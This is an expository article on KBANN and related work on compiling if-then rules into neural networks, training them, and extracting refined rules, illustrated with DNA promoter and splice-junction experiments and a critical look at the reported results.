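# Compiling logical rules into neural networks and extracting rules back out

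## Rules, neural units and the cycle of compiling, training and extracting

Rule compilation and rule extraction are steps in a method for combining expert knowledge with machine learning. Researchers write what specialists know about a task as logical rules, translate the rules into the connections and weights of a neural network, train the network on examples, and then try to extract a corrected set of rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison built an early system of this kind, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), around 1990. Others later extended the approach to richer logics, and more recent work compiles programs into transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

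### Rules and domain theories

An if-then rule has conditions, called antecedents, and a conclusion, called the consequent, which follows when all the antecedents hold. A rule with one consequent and no negated antecedents is a Horn clause. Researchers in this field usually write rules in the notation of the programming language Prolog, with the consequent first, so `A :- B, C` means "A holds if B and C both hold". When several rules share a consequent, any one of them is enough to establish it.

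Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, worked with 14 rules for recognising promoters, the short stretches of bacterial DNA that precede genes and to which the protein RNA polymerase binds. Five of the 14 are enough to show the structure:

```
promoter     :- contact, conformation.
contact      :- minus-35, minus-10.
minus-35     :- @-36 'TTGACA'.
minus-10     :- @-13 'TATAAT'.
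conformation :- @-45 'AA**A'.
```

The expression `@-36 'TTGACA'` means that the letters TTGACA begin 36 positions before the point where the cell starts to copy the gene, and an asterisk matches any letter. Suppose a sequence has all three of the listed patterns. The bottom three rules then give minus-35, minus-10 and conformation. With those in hand the second rule gives contact, and the first gives promoter. Contact and the others are intermediate conclusions: they appear neither in the raw DNA nor in the final answer, but the reasoning passes through them. (Logicians call the function that performs one such round of derivation the immediate-consequence operator, and a later system, CILP, computes it with a network.)

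A domain theory is a set of rules, like this one, that describes what experts believe about a classification task. It is usually incomplete and partly wrong. The rules here are propositional, which means each statement in them is either true or false and contains no variables.

Some domain theories need negated conditions, which take them beyond strict Horn clauses. Towell and Shavlik's other DNA problem concerns splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the stretches that it cuts out. One of their rules classifies a site as a boundary when a certain nine-letter pattern is present and `not(E/I-stop)` holds. Nine further rules derive E/I-stop from the triplets TAA, TAG or TGA at particular positions. No rule derives the *absence* of a stop, so the `not` can only mean that the rules fail to derive one. Treating whatever the rules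 cannot derive as false is called negation as failure. Under this convention, unlike in ordinary logic, learning a new fact can invalidate an earlier conclusion. For example, a sequence that counted as a boundary no longer does once a TAA is found at one of those positions.

### How a unit can act as a rule

A unit in a neural network is a small calculation. It takes the activations $a_j$ of the units that feed into it, multiplies each by the weight $w_j$ of the connection, adds the products, and compares the sum with a number $b$, the bias. A threshold unit (or step unit) outputs 1 if the sum exceeds the bias and 0 if it does not. With two inputs, B and C, and both weights set to 1, the choice of bias decides which rule the unit computes:

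| B | C | Weighted sum | Bias 1.5: `A :- B, C` | Bias 0.5: `A :- B.` and `A :- C.` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A bias of 1.5 gives AND, and a bias of 0.5 gives OR. A negated condition becomes an input with weight −1. For example, the unit for `A :- B, C, not E` also has a bias of 1.5. When B and C hold and E does not, its inputs sum to 2, which exceeds the bias. When E holds as well, the sum drops to 1, which is below the bias.

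The idea is much older than KBANN. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated the firing of a nerve cell as a proposition, because a cell either fires or does not. They gave small networks for OR, for AND, for "this and not that" and for a delay of one time step, and proved that any expression made from those operations can be computed by a network without loops. One of their examples compiles rules into a small network. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a sensation of heat, while one that stays longer produces only cold. McCulloch and Pitts wrote this as two formulas. The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and did not fire two steps earlier. The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then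 built the network from the formulas, starting with the innermost brackets and working outward.

Their networks did not learn, since one of their explicit assumptions was that the net's structure stays fixed over time. Towell and Shavlik credit them and the logician Stephen Kleene with translating rules into threshold units, and claim the idea of training a network built this way as their own contribution.

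Training requires one change to the unit. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight and bias would affect that error. It then moves every weight and bias slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A step unit is useless for this, because a small change in a weight almost always changes its output by nothing at all. Researchers therefore used the logistic unit, which replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

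$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_j w_j a_j \,-\, b\right)}}$$

(Many later texts add the bias where this formula subtracts it, which only reverses its sign.) The smooth curve brings the outputs for true and false closer together. The AND unit from the table now outputs 0.62 when both inputs are true and 0.38 when only one is. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 4 changes these outputs to 0.88 and 0.12, and KBANN uses weights of that size.

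Once a rule is a unit, training can also change it in ways that someone editing symbolic rules might not think of. For example, a rule with three antecedents, each with weight 1, and a bias of 2.5 fires only when all three hold. If training lowers the bias to 1.5, any two are enough, and the rule becomes an M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of its N conditions hold. Expressing the same change in plain Horn clauses would require replacing the single rule with three.

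### The problem around 1990

Training rules was appealing because the two established ways to build a classifier by about 1990 both had serious trouble with tasks like promoter recognition.

One approach was to write the rules by hand, as the builders of expert systems did. Getting the rules from experts was slow. Bloomfield's *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* describes it as a bottleneck that could take months of intensive effort. The finished rules were also brittle. Towell and Shavlik point out that hand-built classifiers typically assume a complete and correct domain theory, which hardly any real task allows, and that the effect of changing one rule becomes difficult to predict as rules multiply and interact. Their own promoter rules, which a colleague had derived from the biological literature, recognise none of the 53 known promoters in the data when applied as written, because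 a real promoter rarely matches every required letter.

The other way was to learn from examples alone. This needed many examples, and in some fields each one required laboratory work. The whole promoter set held 106 sequences, half of them promoters. Each sequence has 57 positions, and the network needs four input units per position. Towell and Shavlik used a standard network with 23 hidden units for comparison, which has more than 5,000 weights between its inputs and its hidden layer alone. A vast number of weight settings fit so few examples equally well. Examples also tend to under-represent rare exceptions, and they do not indicate which features matter in which context. Even a good trained network was very hard to interpret.

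### Compile, train, extract

The two approaches have largely complementary weaknesses, and the compile-train-extract cycle was an attempt to use each to offset the weaknesses of the other. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) describes the cycle in general form, under the names insertion, refinement and extraction.

Compiling rules into a network gives it information that the training examples lack. The rules' antecedents direct the network to the inputs that probably matter, and their intermediate conclusions become hidden units, so the network starts with useful combinations of features. Shavlik suggests thinking of a domain theory as "worth" some number of training examples. On problems where he and his colleagues could collect enough data, standard networks eventually caught up with the compiled ones, so the benefit was greatest when examples were few.

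Training can correct mistakes in the experts' rules. The compiled network also has connections that correspond to no rule, with weights near zero. If the experts missed a DNA position that matters, training can strengthen its connection. It can also reduce the weight of a condition that the experts should have left out.

Extraction is meant to return the corrected knowledge in a form that people can check. Shavlik writes that it can be used to understand what a network has learned, make a scientific discovery explicit, explain individual decisions, and pass the results to another program such as a planner. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, adds that a person who reads the rules may be able to foresee where the classifier will fail. He also suggests using extraction to check software against its specification, but concedes that it gets only about halfway,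 because it allows a comparison with the specification but not a proof. Towell and Shavlik, in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), call extraction the "possibly most difficult" of the three steps.

Rules can also be revised without a network. Programs such as EITHER and Labyrinth-k start from a domain theory and a set of examples, as the cycle does, but edit the rules directly. Shavlik argues that small adjustments to a network's weights are a better way to search the possible corrections than discrete edits to rules. He bases this on Towell's experiments, in which the extracted rules outperformed those of purely symbolic systems, but he admits that the results may be specific to the problems Towell chose.

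Extracted rules take their names for hidden units from the compiled network, where a unit is called "contact" because a rule about contact produced it. Backpropagation does not ensure that the unit continues to represent contact. If training makes it detect something else, an extracted rule that mentions contact will be misleading even if it classifies well. Shavlik raised this as an open problem in 1992.

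### What counts as a good extracted rule

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, provided the scheme that most later work on extraction uses. Two of its measures are easy to confuse. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines them precisely. Let $f_N(x)$ be the network's answer to an input $x$ from the test set, $f_R(x)$ the answer that the extracted rules give, and $h(x)$ the correct answer. Then

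$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \mathrm{Prob}\{f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \mathrm{Prob}\{f_R(x) \neq h(x)\}.$$

Fidelity compares the rules with the network, and accuracy compares them with the truth. Here is an invented test on ten DNA sequences, with P for a promoter and N for anything else:

| Sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
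| Correct answer | P | P | P | P | P | N | N | N | N | N |
| Network | P | P | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | P |
| Extracted rules | P | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | P |

The rules agree with the network on all ten sequences except sequence 2, so their fidelity is 90%. They are correct on only five, so their accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. The rules copy the network closely, but the network performs poorly, with six sequences correct. If the one disagreement had been on sequence 3, where the network is wrong, fidelity would still be 90% but the rules' accuracy would be 70%. In general, the accuracy of the rules and that of the network can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree.

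Rules with perfect fidelity give the same answers as the network, so they have exactly the same accuracy. Zhou notes that several researchers found extracted rules more accurate than the networks they came from, and in those cases increasing fidelity further risks making the rules worse. He recommends ignoring fidelity when the goal is an accurate and readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand a particular network. The compile-train-extract cycle needs both measures. It is meant to produce a better domain theory, so accuracy matters most, but the claim that the network corrected the experts also requires fidelity. Even then, fidelity only shows that the answers match on the test inputs. Two quite different sets of rules can both score 100%, and at most one of them describes how the network gets its answers.

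Comprehensibility is harder to measure. Researchers usually count the rules and the antecedents per rule, assuming that fewer is clearer. Shavlik considered the measurement problem unsolved in 1992, and counting does not really solve it. Diederich reports seven rules with 17 antecedents in total, extracted from a classifier that identified the author of business news articles, and he rates the quality of the rules as high. One of them attributes an article to the author if the word "interest" is absent, "percent" is frequent and "product" is rare. This rule is short but does not explain much. Andrews and colleagues' scheme also includes consistency, which is whether rules extracted after different training runs classify new examples in the same way.

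### Looking inside the network or only at its answers

Andrews and colleagues also sorted extraction methods by how much of the network's interior they use, a property they call translucency.

A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit separately from that unit's weights and bias, then combines these local rules into a theory of the whole network. Searching for the rules is difficult because a unit with 20 inputs has about a million subsets of inputs that might be enough to activate it, and each additional input doubles the number. Practical methods therefore need shortcuts.

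A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and uses only its outputs. In the simplest version, which Diederich applies to support vector machines (another kind of opaque classifier), the researcher trains the classifier, runs it on a fresh set of inputs, and gives those inputs and the resulting outputs to a program that learns rules or decision trees. This works on any classifier, whatever its internal design. Andrews and colleagues put methods that mix the two approaches in a third class, called eclectic. Such a method might use the weights to find out which inputs matter and then query the network about those alone.

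Because a compiled network has a unit for contact, decompositional extraction can return a revised rule for contact, which a biologist can compare with the original. Pedagogical extraction produces rules that go straight from the DNA letters to "promoter". This avoids misinterpreting a hidden unit whose meaning has drifted, but a biologist cannot use the extracted rules to identify which of the original 14 rules was wrong.

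## How KBANN turns a rule set into a trainable network

KBANN gives every statement in a domain theory its own unit. Final conclusions such as promoter become output units, intermediate conclusions such as contact become hidden units, and the facts the rules refer to become input units. A rule's antecedents become weighted connections into the unit for its consequent. Towell and Shavlik translate the rules in seven steps, four of which add things the rules do not contain.

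The rules have to be propositional, because a unit has a single activation and can only represent one fixed statement, such as "there is a T at position −36". A rule about any X and any Y would require the network to record which objects X and Y currently stand for, and Towell and Shavlik knew of no technique for doing this in a neural network. The rules also have to be acyclic, meaning that no statement may depend on itself, even indirectly. If A depended on B and B on A, the network would contain a loop, but ordinary backpropagation assumes that activation flows from inputs to outputs in one pass. Towell and Shavlik do not consider the restriction to acyclic rules fundamental. Training algorithms for networks with loops already existed, and one extension of KBANN could handle recursive grammars.

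Much of the benefit depends on intermediate conclusions, although they are optional. If each final conclusion had a single rule based directly on the DNA letters, the network would have no hidden units and could learn only what one layer of weights can express.

### The seven steps

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the algorithm with this small rule set:

```
A :- B, Z.
Z :- Y, not X.
Y :- S, T.
B :- C, D.
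B :- E, F, G.
```

1. Rewrite the disjunctions. B has two rules with several conditions each, so KBANN creates a new statement for each rule. The two rules become four: `B :- B'`, `B :- B''`, `B' :- C, D` and `B'' :- E, F, G`.
2. Map the rules to a network. Every statement becomes a unit and every condition becomes a connection, which gives 14 units and 13 connections here. This step also sets the weights and biases.
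3. Number the levels. A unit's level is the length of the longest path between it and an input. B', B'' and Y are at level 1, B and Z at level 2, and A at level 3. Z is at level 2 even though one of its conditions, X, is an input, because the path through Y is longer.
4. Add hidden units. This step is optional, and the user decides how many to add and at which levels. The example adds one at level 1.
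5. Add input units for features that the rules never mention but that an expert considers relevant. The promoter rules, for example, do not refer to the first seven letters of the gene itself, but the promoter network has inputs for them.
6. Add connections with weight zero, so that every unit at one level has a connection to every unit at the next. The example now has 43 connections, 30 of which correspond to no rule.
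7. Perturb the network by adding a tiny random number to every weight and bias.

Towell and Shavlik tried several other ways of adding the zero-weight connections and found that linking adjacent levels worked slightly better. The random numbers in the last step break symmetry. Without them, two hidden units added at the same level would start with identical weights and receive identical corrections, so they would remain copies of each other throughout training.

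In *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik applied an earlier version of the algorithm to splice junctions. Their rules described the two types of boundary but not the third category, "neither", so the researchers added four hidden units and connected them to all the inputs and to the "neither" output. The finished network had 286 units: 240 inputs, 3 outputs and 43 hidden units. Training could adjust the incoming weights of only 12 hidden units. The other 31 came from rules that the researchers had marked as definitional, such as those listing which triplets count as a stop. KBANN freezes the weights and biases of these units and gives them no extra connections, because examples should not change what a stop is.

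### Why two rules for one conclusion need separate units

Without the first step, the network would give wrong answers. Towell and Shavlik consider a conclusion Y with two rules, one requiring conditions 1, 2 and 3, and the other requiring conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose all seven conditions feed directly into Y with equal weights $w$. The bias must be below $3w$, or the first rule could never activate the unit. But then conditions 1, 3, 4 and 7, which satisfy neither rule, would also activate it because they add up to $4w$.

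Unequal weights do not help either. If both rules work, the first three weights add up to more than the bias $b$, and so do the last four, so all seven add up to more than $2b$. The same seven conditions can also be split into {1, 2, 4, 5, 6} and {3, 7}, neither of which satisfies a rule. Because the weights still total more than $2b$, at least one of these groups must exceed $b$ and wrongly activate the unit. Giving each rule its own unit, with an OR unit above them, solves the problem.

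A rule whose only condition is negated also needs its own unit when the conclusion has other rules. If the negated condition fed directly into the OR unit with a negative weight, it could only lower the sum, so it could never establish the conclusion. Towell and Shavlik's written procedure rewrites only rules with more than one condition, so it would miss this case, but the sample network in Noordewier and colleagues includes the additional unit.

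### Weights and biases

KBANN scales up the AND and OR units of the previous section by a common factor $w$. A positive condition has the weight $w$, a negated one has $-w$, and the biases are

$$b_{\text{AND}} = \left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)w, \qquad b_{\text{OR}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w,$$

where $P$ is the number of positive conditions. Towell and Shavlik usually set $w$ to 4, a value they found by experiment. Noordewier and colleagues had used 3.

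Take the rule `A :- B, C, D, not(E)`. It has three positive conditions, so the bias is $\frac{5}{2}w$, or 10. The logistic function then gives these outputs:

| True among B, C, D | E | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| two | false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| all three | true | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| two | true | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |

The formula for the bias omits negated conditions because the rule requires them to be false, and a false condition adds nothing to the sum.

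The ½ places the bias halfway between the sum for a satisfied rule and the sum for a rule that misses one condition. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) give a more general form, in which the bias of a conjunction is $Pw - \phi$. The sum for a satisfied rule then exceeds the bias by $\phi$, and the sum for a rule that misses one condition falls short by $w - \phi$. Setting $\phi$ to $w/2$ makes the two margins equal.

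To encode an M-of-N rule, KBANN only has to replace $P$ with $M$. One of the splice-junction rules requires C or T in at least six of ten positions, so the bias for its unit is $5.5w$, or 22. Expressing the same condition in plain Horn clauses would take 210 rules.

### Where the translation stops being exact

Towell and Shavlik write that the compiled network responds "in exactly the same manner" as the rules. That is true of step units. For logistic units, their informal argument assumes that each condition has an activation near 0 or 1, and the formulas above show how near it must be. They cite Towell's *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991) for full proofs.

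Inputs of exactly 0 or 1 cause no difficulty. A satisfied conjunction always exceeds its bias by $w/2$, whether it has two conditions or nine, so with $w = 4$ it outputs 0.88. A near miss, meaning a conjunction with all but one of its conditions met, outputs 0.12. The difficulty starts one level up, where the conditions are themselves hidden units with outputs of 0.88 instead of 1. Each is short by about 0.119, and a conjunction over $P$ of them stays above its bias only if the shortfalls add up to less than one half:

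$$0.119\,P < 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad P \le 4.$$

With four such conditions, the output is 0.52, which barely counts as true. With five, it is 0.41, so the unit counts as false even though all five conditions hold.

An OR unit has the opposite problem, because near misses add up. Four of them contribute 0.48 in total and produce an output of 0.48. A fifth raises the output to 0.59, so the unit counts as true although no rule for it holds. Four near misses can occur in the promoter rules, where all four rules for minus-35 require a G at position −34. If a sequence has the wrong letter there and the right letter everywhere else, the unit for minus-35 outputs 0.48, although the correct answer under the rules is false. In the splice-junction rules, E/I-stop is an OR over nine triplets. It avoids the error only because the triplets overlap, so no stretch of DNA can come within one letter of more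 than four of them without containing one.

Depth makes the shortfall worse. If the five promoter rules from the start of the previous section are compiled on their own and a sequence satisfies all of them, the units for minus-35, minus-10 and conformation output 0.88, contact outputs 0.74, and promoter outputs 0.62, which is still correctly above 0.5. But in a tree of two-condition rules where every branch is three levels deep, the outputs from bottom to top are 0.88, 0.74 and 0.48, so the top unit is incorrectly below 0.5.

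When a yes/no feature is unknown, KBANN sets its input to 0.5, and a conjunction whose other conditions are all met then outputs exactly 0.5. When a DNA letter is unknown, KBANN sets each of the four inputs at that position to 0.25, and such a conjunction outputs 0.27.

A larger weight would widen the limits. For any $w$, a conjunction over satisfied hidden conjunctions works as long as

$$P < \frac{1 + e^{w/2}}{2},$$

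and the same bound applies to the number of near misses that an OR unit can tolerate. A weight of 3 allows two, a weight of 6 allows ten, and a weight of 8 allows 27. The cost is slower learning. Backpropagation multiplies each correction by the slope of the logistic curve, which is $a(1-a)$ for a unit with activation $a$. For a satisfied conjunction this slope is 0.105 when $w$ is 4 but only 0.018 when $w$ is 8. (CILP, a later system, calculates a sufficient weight from the rules instead of using a fixed one.)

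These errors probably matter little for classification, since the rules are only approximately correct and training will change the network's answers anyway. They matter more when comparing the rules extracted after training with the original ones, because part of the difference may have existed before training.

### Training a network that starts out confident

An ordinary network starts with small random weights, so its outputs are usually near the middle of the range and training can easily move them either way. Many of a compiled network's outputs start near 0 or 1, whether or not they are correct, and Towell and Shavlik call these answers confident. The promoter rules reject all 53 known promoters, so a network that reproduces these rules starts out wrong on half of its data.

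The usual error function makes confident mistakes hard to correct. For an output unit with activation $a$ and correct answer $d$, squared error is $\frac{1}{2}(d-a)^2$. The signal that backpropagation sends back from the unit is the rate at which this error changes with the unit's net input (the weighted sum minus the bias):

$$(a - d)\,a(1-a).$$

The slope $a(1-a)$ is close to zero whenever $a$ is close to 0 or 1. A unit that outputs 0.002 for a real promoter is almost as wrong as it can be, but its error signal is close to zero. Rumelhart and colleagues, whose version of backpropagation KBANN uses, had considered this an advantage in ordinary networks because it makes them resistant to noise, since one bad label barely changes a network that is already confident about the example. In a compiled network, however, the confidence comes from the rules, which may be wrong.

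Towell and Shavlik therefore used cross-entropy, an error function that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested for this problem. It treats the output as a probability and penalises a confident mistake very heavily:

$$-\big[\,d \log a + (1-d)\log(1-a)\,\big].$$

When the derivative of this function passes through the logistic curve, the factor $a(1-a)$ cancels, and the signal is simply $a - d$. (Towell and Shavlik use base-2 logarithms, which only multiply it by a constant.) The table compares the size of the two signals for an example that should produce a 1, when the output unit is a conjunction of exact inputs with $w = 4$:

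| Conditions missed | Output | Signal with squared error | Signal with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.12 | 0.092 | 0.88 |
| two | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.998 |

The worse mistake produces the smaller signal with squared error but the larger one with cross-entropy, where it is about 400 times the size of its counterpart. Towell and Shavlik say that, in their experience, cross-entropy improved training time and accuracy on new examples, but they give no figures for the comparison. They also tried penalizing changes to the weights' initial values, but did not use this penalty in the experiments they report.

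Cross-entropy removes the slope only at the output units. At each hidden unit, backpropagation still multiplies the error signal by the unit's slope and the connection's weight. With $w = 4$, the product of the two is 0.42 for a unit whose output is 0.88 or 0.12, and about 0.01 for a conjunction with two unmet conditions. A promoter that lacks several expected letters therefore produces very little correction to the units that detect those letters. Shavlik mentions the folk wisdom that backpropagation works poorly in networks with many hidden layers because the error signal becomes too diffuse. He adds that the problem is worse for compiled networks, which often have many layers because their rules do, and he leaves open whether symbolic knowledge could help direct the signal.

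### Fu's rule-based network

Li Min Fu developed a very similar system at about the same time that also used rules to set a network's structure and weights. Shavlik notes that its rules could carry certainty factors, numbers that express how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. KBANN has no equivalent and gives every condition in a rule the same initial weight, which Towell and Shavlik list among its limitations.

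KBANN differs from Fu's system mainly in how it handles disjunctions. Fu's OR units used an activation function that has no derivative at some points, so backpropagation could not train them. He therefore put only one type of unit in each layer and used a different learning method for each type. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that this worked well in a study of medical diagnosis, but object that it ties the system to its own learning procedure. KBANN uses logistic units for both AND and OR, so any method that adjusts weights from classified examples can train the whole network. Fu (1993), in *Knowledge-based connectionism for revising domain theories*, describes KBCNN, which follows much the same plan as KBANN. It links concepts according to the domain knowledge, chooses weights that preserve their meaning, adds hidden units and connections where appropriate, and then reduces the error on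 examples.

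## What KBANN achieved on two DNA problems, and why

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoter recognition and splice-junction recognition, the two DNA problems used as examples above. The compiled rules helped a great deal when training examples were scarce, but much less, or not at all, when examples were plentiful. Later work on the promoter rules suggests that much of the gain on promoters came from one simple correction.

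### The sequences and the rules

Each of the 106 examples in the promoter problem runs from 50 positions before the point where copying starts to seven positions after it. The 53 promoters come from the bacterium *E. coli*. All 53 non-promoters come from a single 1,500-letter sequence, according to the notes that accompany the data, *E. coli promoter gene sequences (DNA) with associated imperfect domain theory* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990).

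The full promoter rules include four alternative patterns for minus-35 and four for minus-10, each specifying three to six letters. The four alternatives for conformation span more of the sequence, and the longest specifies 17 letters. No sequence in the data set satisfies the rules, so they correctly classify only the 53 non-promoters.

The splice-junction set is much larger, with 3,190 sequences of 60 letters. Noordewier and colleagues took them from primate genes in GenBank, a public DNA database. About a quarter are centred on an exon/intron boundary (E/I), where the kept stretch comes first, another quarter on the reverse boundary (I/E), and the rest on neither. The "neither" sequences come from the same genes as the boundaries. Noordewier and colleagues considered this more realistic than the usual practice of generating random letters in the right proportions, because real DNA is far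 from random.

The splice-junction rules classify 61% of the examples correctly, but answering "neither" every time would be right on about half. They recognise only 40% of the I/E boundaries and 3% of the E/I boundaries. Like the promoter rules, they are too specific, with conditions that many real sequences don't meet.

### Comparison with learning from examples alone

Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with six programs that learn only from examples: standard backpropagation; ID3, which builds decision trees; nearest neighbour, which gives a new sequence the class of the most similar known ones; PEBLS, a refinement of nearest neighbour for symbolic data; Perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights; and Cobweb, which sorts examples into clusters. On promoters they also tried two methods from biologists. Stormo's method counts how often each letter occurs at each position in known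 promoters and uses those counts to score new sequences. O'Neill's method is a set of filters that he refined by hand.

For promoters, Towell and Shavlik used leave-one-out testing, in which a program trains on 105 sequences, classifies the remaining one, and repeats this for each of the 106 sequences. Most of the programs are sensitive to the order of the examples, so they ran the test with eleven orderings. They also trained each network from ten sets of starting weights and averaged the ten outputs before classifying, so KBANN alone required 11,660 networks.

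KBANN made the fewest errors. Harley and colleagues list these counts from the first round of tests, in 1990:

| Method | Errors on 106 sequences |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Backpropagation | 8 |
| O'Neill's filters | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour | 13 |
| ID3 | 19 |

In the fuller 1994 comparison, KBANN also beat the other programs and Stormo's method. Towell and Shavlik report that its advantage over the programs on promoters was statistically significant at the 99.5% level. But repeating a test with new orderings and starting weights averages out only luck in the training, not luck in which 106 sequences the biologists collected. If KBANN's four errors in the table were all among backpropagation's eight, the two methods would disagree on just four sequences, and two equally good methods would split those four entirely in KBANN's favour one time in 16. Any other overlap between the errors would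 be even weaker evidence.

The way Towell and Shavlik counted errors also makes the results look better. In the 1994 promoter comparison, a sequence counted as an error only if a program misclassified it in most of the eleven orderings. They acknowledge that this always lowers the count. Compared with a simple average, it lowered the count by less than one error for Perceptron and by one or two for most of the others, while Cobweb's error rate would more than double under a simple average. A difference of one or two errors matters because the best total is only around four.

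The designers of PEBLS reported four errors on the promoter set, which would tie it with KBANN. Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce this result with their own implementation, so the ranking of PEBLS depends on which implementation one trusts.

Another weakness is that the non-promoters come from a single 1,500-letter sequence, so a classifier could do well by learning the peculiarities of that sequence instead of what makes a promoter. For example, A and T make up about 58% of the letters in the promoters and 51% in the non-promoters, although some of that difference must come from promoter patterns such as TATAAT.

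On splice junctions, the comparison used 1,000 of the 3,190 examples and ten-fold cross-validation, which means that each program trained on nine tenths of them and classified the remaining tenth, ten times over. The error percentages for each class come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* (1991). The last column combines them on the assumption that half the examples are "neither" and a quarter belong to each type of boundary:

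| Method | Neither | E/I | I/E | Overall (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | 4.62 | 7.56 | 8.47 | 6.3 |
| Backpropagation | 5.29 | 5.74 | 10.75 | 6.8 |
| PEBLS | 6.86 | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.4 |
| Perceptron | 3.99 | 16.32 | 17.41 | 10.4 |
| ID3 | 8.84 | 10.58 | 13.99 | 10.6 |
| Cobweb | 11.80 | 15.04 | 9.46 | 12.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.11 | 11.65 | 9.09 | 20.7 |

KBANN has the lowest overall error rate but is not the best in any single class. Towell and Shavlik call its lead over backpropagation and PEBLS here marginal, and the lead over backpropagation depends on how they counted. When they took a simple average over individual networks, also with 900 training examples, KBANN was 1.2 percentage points worse than backpropagation.

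### How the advantage changes with more examples

To measure how many training examples the rules could replace, Towell and Shavlik set aside about a quarter of each dataset for testing and trained KBANN and standard networks on growing portions of the rest. With small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower on both problems. The gap shrank steadily as the training sets grew. With the largest sets, KBANN's error rate was about four points lower on promoters but two points higher on splice junctions.

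The curves also show that KBANN needed fewer examples than the standard network to approach its final error rate. On promoters, KBANN came within five points of that rate after about 15 examples, while the standard network needed more than 50 to approach its own. On splice junctions, KBANN needed roughly a third as many examples as the standard network. Noordewier and colleagues had found the same pattern with the earlier version of the algorithm. KBANN made fewer than half as many errors as a standard network when trained on 100 or fewer examples, but its error rate was slightly higher with large numbers of examples, at 6.4% against 5.5%.

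These curves are better evidence for KBANN than the leave-one-out totals, because the early gap is large and appears on two problems, one of which has 798 test sequences. The four-point gap at the end of the promoter curve is much less reliable. Each promoter test set held only 26 sequences, so four points is about one sequence per test set.

Towell and Shavlik offer two explanations for the reversal on splice junctions. The first is that the rules for that problem have few intermediate conclusions and so give the network little more than a single layer of weights could learn. They could not test this because no better rules existed. The second is that the rules may keep the network near the experts' solution when the data would support a different one. This would do no harm while examples are scarce but would become a handicap once there were enough to find the better solution, which fits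 the shape of the curve.

### Comparison with other programs that revise rules

Towell and Shavlik also compared KBANN on promoters with the two symbolic programs mentioned earlier, because beating backpropagation did not establish that a neural network was the right tool for revising rules. EITHER uses ID3 to find minimal corrections to the rules, while Labyrinth-k builds its initial clusters from the rules and then refines them as Cobweb would. The designers of both programs supplied their own results, obtained with almost the same procedure. KBANN's error rate was at least five points lower throughout. Towell and Shavlik made no such comparison on splice junctions, where EITHER could not run because it did not accept negated conditions.

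FOCL, a program that can also revise rules with variables, had a different problem. It could not use the promoter rules as they stood, since they gave every training example the same answer. After a slight modification to the rules, it had an error rate of 14.2% with 80 training examples, against 7.5% for KBANN. (KBANN's 7.5% is about twice the rate implied by four errors in 106. The training sets were smaller, and Towell and Shavlik used simple averages for most of the later promoter tests.)

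Part of KBANN's lead simply reflects the strength of backpropagation, which did better than ID3 and Labyrinth on these data even without any rules. To separate the two effects, Towell and Shavlik calculated how much of the underlying algorithm's error each program removed by using the rules:

$$\text{improvement} = 100 \times \frac{\text{error without rules} - \text{error with rules}}{\text{error without rules}}.$$

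KBANN had the largest improvement by this measure too, so it also made better use of the rules.

*Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases* (Mahoney and Mooney, 1993) presented RAPTURE, a network whose weights are certainty factors and which can add new rules during training. Mahoney and Mooney report that RAPTURE was generally more accurate with fewer examples than KBANN and EITHER, which Mooney had co-designed, on problems involving promoters, soybean diseases and bacterial infections. As with KBANN, the evidence comes from the people who built the system, but it counts against attributing the results to anything unique to KBANN. Both RAPTURE and KBANN let many small pieces of evidence add up to a conclusion, which strict rules do not.

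### Structure, starting weights and features

A compiled network differs from a standard one in both its arrangement of units and its starting weights. Towell and Shavlik tried to find out which of these mattered on the promoter problem.

They first copied the compiled network and replaced every weight and bias that came from a rule with a random value between −0.5 and 0.5. If the structure was responsible for KBANN's success, this copy should have done as well as the original. Over 110 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the copy made significantly more errors than the original and took longer to train. It was also slightly less accurate than a standard network, but that difference was not significant. These results are not very surprising, because KBANN connects every unit to all units one level below. Once the weights are random, little remains of the rules except the number of units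 and their division into layers.

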